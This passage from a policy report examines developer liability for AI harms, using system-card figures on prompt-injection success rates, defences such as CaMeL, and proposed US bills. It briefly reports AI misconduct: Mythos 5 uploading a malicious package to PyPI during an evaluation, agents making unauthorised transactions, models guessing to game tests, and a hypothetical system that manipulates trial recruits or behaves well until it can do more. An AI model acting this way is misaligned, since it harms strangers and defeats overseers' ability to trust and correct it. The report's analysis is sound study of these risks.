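Developers publish these measurements in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic gives results with and without its added safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which inspect web pages and files for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In some products, "auto mode" adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has fewer results. Both companies use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public competitions. The table shows Anthropic's results with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

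| Test | Safeguards | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios | None | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Same | Probes | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Opus 5: 0.18% |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios | None | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Same | Probes | Opus 4.8: 5.11% | Opus 5: 0.25% |
| Browser, 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios | None | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.7% |
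| Same | Auto mode | Opus 4.8: 0.08% | Opus 5: 0% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | None | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan (larger set), at least one success in 15 attempts | On for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

The first six rows give the share of attempts that succeed, which understates the threat from an attacker who keeps trying. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 worked, but 200 attempts per scenario produced at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or in four with the probes on.

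OpenAI also attacks its models with an automated system called GPT-Red. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time before Astra and 0.21% of the time with it.

Older results suggest that most of this progress is recent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and a series of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts broke Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-screen scenarios without safeguards, which would be 11 out of 14. For Opus 5 it was one out of 14, though the attackers may not have been equally skilled.

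Progress has also been uneven. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 worked, hardly fewer than on Opus 4.8, while 0.93% worked on the cheaper Sonnet 5. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't make a model resistant. Developers have to train for resistance, which is fairly good evidence that they are deliberately spending money on the problem.

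### Hallucination rates

Hallucination rates are harder to track, because companies keep changing the questions they test models on. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o1 hallucinated 16% of the time and its successor o3 33%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers, with reasoning on, were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake, and reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. If Sol made some of the flagged mistakes, OpenAI chose those conversations because Sol had failed on them, so a model that was no more accurate overall would still do better on them.

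The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured how often Google's models give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't get a question right. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer in 88% of these cases, no better than its predecessor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 50%.

### What nobody can compare

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests differently, so the Gray Swan rows aren't enough to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Even the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, which may be enough to explain that gap. Anthropic also tested Claude without added safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

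Google is even harder to compare with other developers. It runs automated attacks on its own Gemini models, and used what it learned from Gemini 2.0 to strengthen Gemini 2.5. But Anthropic warns that the Gray Swan result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others, because competitors developed some of the attacks against that model.

Both companies have also stopped reporting older tests that their models nearly always pass. This is sensible, because such tests can't distinguish a good model from a better one, but it interrupts the series of comparable results every year or so. None of the tests estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The testers choose strong attacks and allow many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each try.

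### Bounties, published defences and delays

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its latest models and published the results in earlier system cards. It released Opus 5 while the bounty for that model was still being set up. Google started a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. The programme pays for attacks that make a product act against its user, such as by unlocking the user's front door, but not for getting a model to state a falsehood.

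Developers also give defences away. David C credits researchers at Google and the university ETH Zurich with CaMeL, one of the first major designs that limit what a hijacked system can do. In CaMeL, one model plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and a second reads that text but can't call tools. A system using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

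Some products have come out late or in limited form. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Chrome extension to only 1,000 subscribers at first, because attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The delay lost Anthropic some customers for a few months.

The companies don't disclose in their system cards how much they spend on any of this. The closest figure is OpenAI's statement that it monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers at "significant compute cost", but that monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Pledges are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it.

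### Customers and reputation

Demand from business customers is the most likely reason for the progress on prompt injection. A deployer loses its own money when an attacker tricks its agent into making a payment, so it has good reason to ask about attack rates before buying. Companies usually advertise what their customers care about, and Anthropic has advertised Opus 5's resistance to these attacks. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, was more excited that Opus 5 was "our least prompt injectable model yet" than about its other scores. In its card for the model, Anthropic also names competitors and says that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely to fall to an attack.

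At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. If resistance to prompt injection raised sales by 0.1%, it would bring in about $67 million a year. Under a liability cap of 12 months' fees, only a very large customer could recover close to that much.

Reputation gives developers a similar incentive, which also applies to hallucinations. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a false claim about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors were probably reacting as much to the fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft as to the error itself, but a loss like that gives executives reason to take errors seriously even without a lawsuit.

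Both pressures depend on somebody noticing the failure and blaming the right company. An employee whose records leak from a mailbox may never find out, and isn't a customer who could leave. The deployer does care if the leak becomes public, which gives third parties some indirect protection, though this protection is weakest for leaks that are unlikely to become public.

Customers overlook the risk of rare disasters for a different reason, which is that even a risky developer will usually have a clean record. The developer whose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion failure has a 99.5% chance of a clean record over five years. A rival that spends enough to halve the yearly risk has a 99.75% chance. Customers will almost certainly see no difference, so the rival can't charge for the $25 million a year of expected harm that it prevents. Tsoy models market incentives only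 for lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Outsiders can try to estimate such risks from the developer's own assessments, but these depend heavily on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold "ultimately a function of vibes", though he agrees that most of them turn out well.

### Lawsuits and regulators

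Fear of lawsuits could explain some of what developers do. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, and Astra's system card reports tests on self-harm, emotional reliance and users under 18, the subjects on which families have sued the company. Newspapers and legislators were also pressing OpenAI on these subjects, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason.

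But lawsuits don't explain the progress on prompt injection very well, because hardly anyone has sued a developer over a hijacked agent. Developers might be preparing for courts to allow such claims in future. If so, they would have more reason to prevent the injuries that the law already recognises than to prevent thefts and leaks.

Regulators can act even when no victim has a good legal claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Prompt injection could plausibly meet the first two conditions, since nobody can avoid an instruction they can't see. The third resembles the Hand formula, so a developer that had skipped a cheap defence would be in a worse position than one that had used every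 known defence. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

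The inquiry only began that summer, so it can't have caused the improvements up to Opus 5, although it may affect the next models. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice; it has to obtain an order first, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. An order could still be expensive to obey, and unlike a customer, the FTC could act to protect people who never dealt with the developer. But it has no obvious way to make a developer pay for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

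### Safety that also sells

Some safety work improves the product, so developers would want to do it even without liability. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. An agent that buys the wrong thing is a nuisance to its user even if nobody else is hurt, and one that needs less supervision can do more work.

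This motive no longer applies when safety makes a product less useful. A model that declined every doubtful question would hallucinate much less, but many users would switch to one that answered. CaMeL's users would lose about one in 12 completed tasks in return for protection against attacks that most of them may never face.

Developers sometimes accept that kind of loss. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company sends some requests, including ones on cybersecurity, to a weaker model. These safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, and they catch some harmless requests. Only selected partners got the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 again accepts that the company will block some harmless uses. These measures mostly protect strangers whom a hacker might attack, so customer demand is a poor explanation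 for them. Anthropic may fear regulators or a public disaster, or its staff may believe what they say about the dangers.

Such beliefs vary by company. FAR.AI found xAI's Grok 4.5 far cheaper to break than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All three developers operate under the same American law and sell into much the same market. If legal and market pressures alone were enough to protect third parties, a model so much easier to break would have been hard to sell.

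Well-intentioned developers also miss problems. During one of Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software, putting strangers at risk. Anthropic responded seriously, but only after the upload. It published an account of this and other incidents, attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning in the model, and gave the evaluation group METR at least eight weeks to review what had happened.

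### Falling rates and growing use

Developers evidently have some incentive to reduce these failures. It doesn't follow that the incentive is big enough, or even that total harm is falling. Yearly losses are

tasks × share of tasks attacked × success rate × loss per success.

System cards measure only the third of these. Without precautions, the running example has 500 successful attacks a year, costing $10 million. If the success rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while use grows twentyfold, there will be 1,000 successful attacks and losses will double to $20 million, even though the average task is ten times safer. Losses will rise further if deployers respond to the lower success rate by giving their agents access to bigger accounts.

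Use is likely to keep growing as prices fall. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens in June 2026, and five months later Anthropic priced its successor at $8 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Wider use can bring more attacks, as it did with SQL injection. David C notes that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, once databases had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the problem.

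We can't tell from rising losses or falling rates whether developers spend enough. Even when losses rise, the extra tasks may be worth far more than the extra thefts. The table illustrates this with the simplified version of Guerra and colleagues' model, in which the best research budget grows with the square root of use. It compares a developer that gains the full value of the losses it prevents with one that gains only half, before and after use grows twentyfold.

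| | Gains all of the savings | Gains half of the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Research before | $2.0m | $1.4m |
| Losses before | $2.0m | $2.8m |
| Research after | $8.9m | $6.3m |
| Losses after | $8.9m | $12.6m |
| Fall in losses per task | 78% | 78% |

Both developers more than quadruple their research budgets, and both can advertise a 78% improvement, but the second developer still leaves losses about 40% higher than it should. A buyer or regulator who saw only their system cards would see the same rate of progress at each. To tell which was spending too little, they would also need to know what the research cost and how much the victims lost.

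## What would the proposed changes to liability do?

A developer that pays for the harm its model causes has to decide for itself how much research is worthwhile, so no regulator needs to know what the research costs. This makes liability attractive to politicians who don't want to write safety rules. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent thinks existing law can hold them liable. Legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubt it, because few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or who pays when an agent goes wrong.

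### Bills before Congress

None of the bills in the table had become law by October 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August, the Take It Down Act on intimate images.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest status |
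|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they publish documentation | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Make developers and deployers take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Draft, March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports for the most advanced models | Introduced July 2026 |
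| Senate negotiators' plan | Make companies design safe products and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers liable if they don't reasonably limit their models' hacking | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

Of these, only the CLAIM Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, would clearly give the developer in the running example a reason to look for a better defence. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The other liability bills mostly base liability on whether the developer was careless or its design was defective, and a developer that already uses the best known methods can usually show that neither is true.

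Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to models that hacked other organisations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A developer can be negligent without being reckless, so it could ignore many precautions worth their cost and still avoid liability under this plan.

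The AI LEAD Act, written by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is closer to ordinary product liability. Victims would normally have to point to a reasonable alternative design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that victims could win without one if the design was manifestly unreasonable. That exception might cover a model that obeys most planted instructions, but probably not the best model on the market.

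The AI LEAD Act could also weaken deployers' incentives. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the court must dismiss a deployer that neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it, if the developer is in the case and can pay. A deployer that carelessly gave its agent access to the whole mailbox has arguably done neither. State law might still make that deployer pay, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

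### Strict liability

In the running example, strict developer liability with a defence against careless deployers produces both precautions and the lowest total cost, $5 million a year. Weil wants courts to impose strict liability under the existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at Hawley's hearing. Deven Desai of Georgia Tech made a similar case in November.

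Courts may refuse to extend the doctrine, because it generally covers only uncommon activities and people use chatbots every day. Weil can reply that the dangerous activity is training and releasing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies do. A legislature could avoid the argument by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would. The act is a model bill for states, written by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

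The model bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. It makes them strictly liable if their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in 12 months. Developers can't use a model's autonomy as a defence, and customers can't sign away their claims or promise to cover the developer's liability. Without this last rule, developers could use their present contracts to pass the cost back to deployers.

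The $10 million of losses in the running example is a hundredth of the threshold, even if stolen money counts as property damage, so the bill would do nothing about ordinary prompt injection. It also creates odd incentives for developers near the threshold. A developer whose model causes $1.1 billion of damage a year could escape the bill entirely by preventing $100 million of that damage, while one whose model causes $900 million would save nothing under the bill by preventing all of it.

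The bill also exempts deployers, though they remain liable under other laws. It gives developers no defence when a customer was careless. If a hospital connected an agent to its drug pumps without any controls and patients died, the developer could have to pay. The institute made this choice because deployers have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. But the hospital can control the pumps' permissions, so a defence for careless deployment would improve the bill.

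Sceptics fear that strict liability would reduce access to AI and discourage open models. Under the institute's bill, a developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or its descendants. If such a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, a developer rich enough to pay should expect to lose about $250 million over the five years. Releasing the model is worthwhile if it brings the public $1 billion of benefits, but the developer gives it away and collects none of them.

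A government that wants such a model released could pay the developer, instead of leaving victims to bear the losses. This answers the objection in theory, but few governments have a programme that could judge which models deserve the money. Strict liability would also mainly deter developers with assets to lose. A foreign laboratory with no American assets could keep publishing, and several Republican senators at Hawley's hearing worried about falling behind China. Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but these would help with Chinese developers only if China signed one.

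### Punitive damages for near misses

Even under strict liability, a developer can't pay more than it owns, so Weil would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could easily have happened. In one of Weil's examples, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can be compensated, but the same tendency to deceive could have caused far more harm in a more powerful system, and Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well.

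Take again the developer with $10 billion of assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion failure. Ordinary damages leave $40 million of its expected yearly harm uncovered. A court could set the punitive damages for each near miss at

uncovered expected harm per year ÷ near misses per year.

If near misses are ten times as common as the failure itself, one happens every 100 years on average and the damages are $4 billion, which the developer can pay. A $20 million safety measure that halves the chance of both events now saves the developer $25 million a year instead of $5 million, so the developer adopts it.

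If near misses are only as common as catastrophes, the formula gives $40 billion, which the developer can't pay. Weil concedes that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as an insurer could cover if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks if there are only ten. In that case, Weil suggests, governments might need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

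A developer might also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes rarer. Weil mentions that a system might behave well until it could do something more ambitious. If training removed only the small, visible misbehaviour, the developer would save up to $40 million a year, but the large risk would remain. A well-informed court would raise the damages for each near miss to compensate, but nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate either number.

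American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be valid. If a near miss did $1 million of harm, a $4 billion award would be 4,000 times the compensation. A 1993 case gives Weil's proposal some support because the Court considered how much harm the defendant's conduct could have caused, but no court has extended that reasoning nearly that far.

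### Making developers pay what others can't

Hay and Spier's residual liability rule would make the developer cover only what the deployer or user can't pay. It would change nothing in the running example if every deployer could pay its own damages. If instead five of the ten deployers had no assets, and all the losses fell on outsiders who can sue, the developer would have to pay the damages those five owed.

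Under deployer liability alone, the five poor deployers don't buy controls, and their agents cause $5 million of harm. The five solvent deployers buy controls and would gain $1.5 million from the research. That is less than the $2 million it costs, so the developer doesn't do it, and the total cost is $8 million. Under the residual rule, the developer pays the poor deployers' damages. The research cuts these from $5 million to $2 million, so the developer does it, and the total cost falls to $5.5 million. This is still above the best possible result of $5 million, only because the poor deployers don't buy controls.

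The developer would have to collect 40 cents a task to cover each poor deployer's remaining losses. It might instead refuse to serve small companies, as DuPont refused to supply implant makers. Or it could accept any small company that carried liability insurance, and a good insurer would check the company's controls. Some start-ups would still lose access, including safe ones that couldn't afford a policy.

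None of the main bills adopts this rule, and the AI LEAD Act does the reverse. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. This addresses the problem of free foreign models. A deployer that switched to one to avoid an American developer's higher fees would take on the foreign developer's liability, and so would have a reason to ask how safe the model was. The bill would also bar foreign developers from deploying AI systems in the United States unless they appoint an agent there whom victims can serve with a lawsuit.

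### Limits on caps and disclaimers

The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI. The rule would cover contracts between developers and deployers as well as consumer contracts. A court might well find a liability cap of one year's fees unreasonable when the developer can predict losses several times larger. Without the cap, a fully liable developer in the running example would have a reason to do the research.

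Even if a liability cap is struck out, a deployer that loses money to a thief would still have to show that the model was defective or that the developer broke a promise. A statute that limits caps will therefore change little unless it says which losses victims can recover, including purely financial ones.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for relying more on contracts. In his plan, AI systems representing the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover but offer a hospital much less. Negotiated terms would let fees reflect each customer's risk, which a standard contract does badly. Developers that joined the system would get a shield against tort claims in return.

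The plan works best for losses that fall on the two contracting firms. Neither has much reason to bargain for generous payments to a stranger whose records might leak. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms and suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But the quality of the shield would then depend on those minimum terms, and lawmakers would again have to decide how much the developer should pay. Ball also accepts that such contracts wouldn't handle catastrophes.

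### Published failure rates

Buyers can't reward a safer AI model if they can't recognise one. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the best results come when the expert is liable and can see how accurate the AI is. A law could move the market towards that result by requiring independent testers to publish each AI model's failure rates.

In the running example, deployers who think 1% of attacks succeed would offer only $600,000 for the research. A published test showing the true rate of 5% would raise their offer to as much as $3 million. A developer with weak bargaining power might still collect too little to cover the cost, and deployers won't pay to protect strangers who can't sue them.

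Congress has come closest to this with the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, the Act's requirements include model cards, independent audits and incident reports, and they grow with the size of the developer. But its reporting standards cover catastrophic risk, and a bank couldn't learn from a summary of a developer's risk management how often the model obeys a planted instruction.

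The tests needn't be expensive. A tester needs about 600 independent attack attempts on each model to distinguish one that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, and about 6,000 on each to distinguish failure rates of 0.5% and 0.2%. Automated attackers can easily make that many. But a tester couldn't detect a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that depends on events outside the test, however many attempts they made.

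Developers may train their models to pass the test instead of making them safer. Models have already learned to guess from tests that gave no credit for "I don't know". Testers can reduce the problem by writing new attacks for each round, keeping them secret until the round ends, and penalising wrong answers more than abstentions. They also need to test common combinations of models and permissions.

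Testers also need the right incentives. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an earlier draft of the federal framework that would have required audits of large developers every six months and protected the auditors from liability. Few firms would take the work if missing a flaw could leave them owing billions, but a protected auditor loses little by being lenient to the company that pays it. Having the state choose the auditor would remove much of the temptation to be lenient.

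### Immunity in return for disclosure or certification

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they did something useful in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as the carrot, because a company that has nothing to fear from lawsuits can be open about its problems. Ramakrishnan also worries that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers, but instead proposes giving regulators or independent experts the power to check that developers are looking.

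Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. A developer that publishes documents on how its model works and where it fails would be immune from suits over the professional's mistakes, unless the developer was reckless or committed deliberate misconduct. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

This arrangement resembles the best case in De Chiara and colleagues' model. It could work well for a doctor with malpractice insurance, who has good reason to check the answers and to pay for a better AI model. But that depends on how much detail the documents give. A doctor can't learn from a general description of a model's weaknesses how often it gets a drug dose wrong. Without that information, neither liability nor demand would give the developer a reason to improve the model.

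Certification could replace disclosure. Hyperdimensional considers two versions: a central regulator that grants developers immunity or firm limits on liability, and a body that sets best practices, with protection for developers who follow them. Under the second version, a developer with its own new method could skip the standard practices and accept the liability.

The result depends on what the certificate requires. If the developer in the running example can get one for following current practice, it has no reason to do the research. If it has to keep attackers below a 2% success rate, it faces $5 million of liability without the research and none with it, so it spends the $2 million. But a further method that cost $500,000 a year and cut the rate from 2% to 1% would prevent $1 million of losses and save the certified developer nothing. Immunity also leaves the remaining 20 cents of losses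 per task out of the developer's fee, so people use the model too much unless somebody else pays the victims.

The Trump administration hasn't settled whether developers should be liable. Bessent wants creators to pay, but according to The Fulcrum, the White House's policy framework is that developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If that rule applied to jailbreaks, a victim could sue only the attacker, who may be anonymous or penniless, and the developer would have no legal reason to strengthen its safeguards.

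### A state backstop

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US nuclear industry shares the cost of major accidents. Each plant now carries $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay more. Hyperdimensional suggests that a similar arrangement may eventually suit catastrophic AI risks, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs.

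A backstop would have opposite effects on poor and rich developers. Suppose a developer must be able to pay the first $20 billion of a $50 billion failure, from insurance or its own money, and the state pays the rest. The safety measure still costs $20 million a year and halves a 1-in-1,000 risk.

| Developer | Saving from the measure under full liability | Saving with a $20bn limit |
|---|---|---|
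| Has $10bn of assets | $5m | $10m |
| Has more than $50bn of assets | $25m | $10m |

The liability cap makes the poor developer more careful, but not enough to buy the safety measure, and the rich developer, which would have bought it without the cap, no longer does. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI partly for this reason, arguing that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would make the most advanced AI safe.

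The state could fix the incentive by charging for its share of the risk. A fair premium for the top $30 billion would be $30 million a year, or $15 million with the measure in place. Both developers would then save $25 million by adopting it. But the state would have to estimate a risk that private insurers say they can't price, and developers would lobby for a low figure.

Nuclear owners do have another reason to be careful. Each has to help pay for an accident at any owner's plant, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they founded an institute that inspects its members' reactors. A few AI developers could watch each other in the same way. But they would have to show their methods to competitors, and a developer that shared its damages with two others would pay only a third of the cost of its own mistakes.

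### Safety rules instead of lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared holding firms liable after an accident with regulating their safety beforehand. Liability works better when firms know more than the regulator about their risks and precautions. It also costs less to run, since the legal system acts only when someone gets hurt. Regulation works better when firms couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims often wouldn't sue.

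In the running example, a rule requiring every deployer to have controls can do worse or better than liability. Suppose one deployer's agent reads only internal files and causes just $100,000 of losses a year. Controls would cost $100,000 and prevent $50,000 of losses, so the rule would waste $50,000, while a liable deployer would sensibly do without them. But suppose an ordinary deployer's agent leaks strangers' records and only one victim in ten discovers where the leak came from. The controls prevent $500,000 of harm but save the deployer only $50,000 in damages, so under liability it drops them, and the rule does much better.

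AI has all of these features. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability. Catastrophes could exceed anyone's assets, and victims of leaks often can't identify the model, which favours rules. In a second 1984 paper, Shavell proposed using both. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose without lawsuits, and liability encourages firms with unusually dangerous activities to exceed it. Courts shouldn't then excuse a firm merely because it met the minimum.

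The Senate plan would combine the two in some form. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state AI laws. If it also overrode ordinary state injury law, victims would lose most of the claims they now have. The two can be separated, since Ball has drafted a federal statute that would set uniform duties for developers while leaving state common law alone.

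Rules can't easily require a discovery, even though they can require known precautions. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) suggests research prizes or subsidies, which a charge on use could fund. In the running example, losses are 20 cents per task with both precautions in place. Charging that amount on each of the 10 million tasks run in a year would raise $2 million, which is the cost of the research. The charge would also stop deployers from running tasks worth less than the harm they cause.

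The charge would work better still if it depended on independently tested failure rates. Deployers with controls would pay 50 cents a task for a model with a 5% attack success rate and 20 cents for one with a 2% rate. The safer model could then sell for up to 30 cents more per task, or $3 million in total, which would give the developer a reason to do the research without a subsidy. The government wouldn't have to choose which research to fund, and no victim would have to prove anything. But errors in the test would make the charge wrong, and a developer without much bargaining power would collect only part of the difference.

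The government could instead spend the revenue on no-fault compensation for victims, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "the net". The United States has run a scheme of this kind for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. People injured by vaccines can usually show what they were given and when, but someone whose records leaked would first have to show that an AI agent leaked them.

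### The proposals compared

The table compares each proposal with American law and contracts in late 2026. "Strong" and "some" describe how much new incentive a proposal would create, and "weaker" means it would reduce an existing incentive. The scores are judgements based on the arguments above. They assume that the strict liability rule has a defence against careless deployers and users, and that the charge depends on tested failure rates.

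| Proposal | Developer research | Deployer controls | User checking | Restraint on volume of use | Preventing catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict developer liability | Strong | Some | None | Strong | Some, up to the developer's assets |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Some, on extreme risks | None | None | None | Strong if near misses are common |
| Developer pays what others can't | Some | None | None | Some | Some, up to the developer's assets |
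| Limits on caps and disclaimers | Some, if customers have a claim | Weaker | Weaker | Some | None |
| Published failure rates | Some | Some | Some | None | None |
| Immunity for disclosure or certification | Some, up to the standard | None | Some, by professionals | Weaker | Weaker |
| State backstop with a liability limit | None | None | None | Weaker | Some for poor developers, weaker for rich ones |
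| Safety rules | Some, for known methods | Strong | None | None | Some |
| Charge per task | Strong | None | None | Strong | None |
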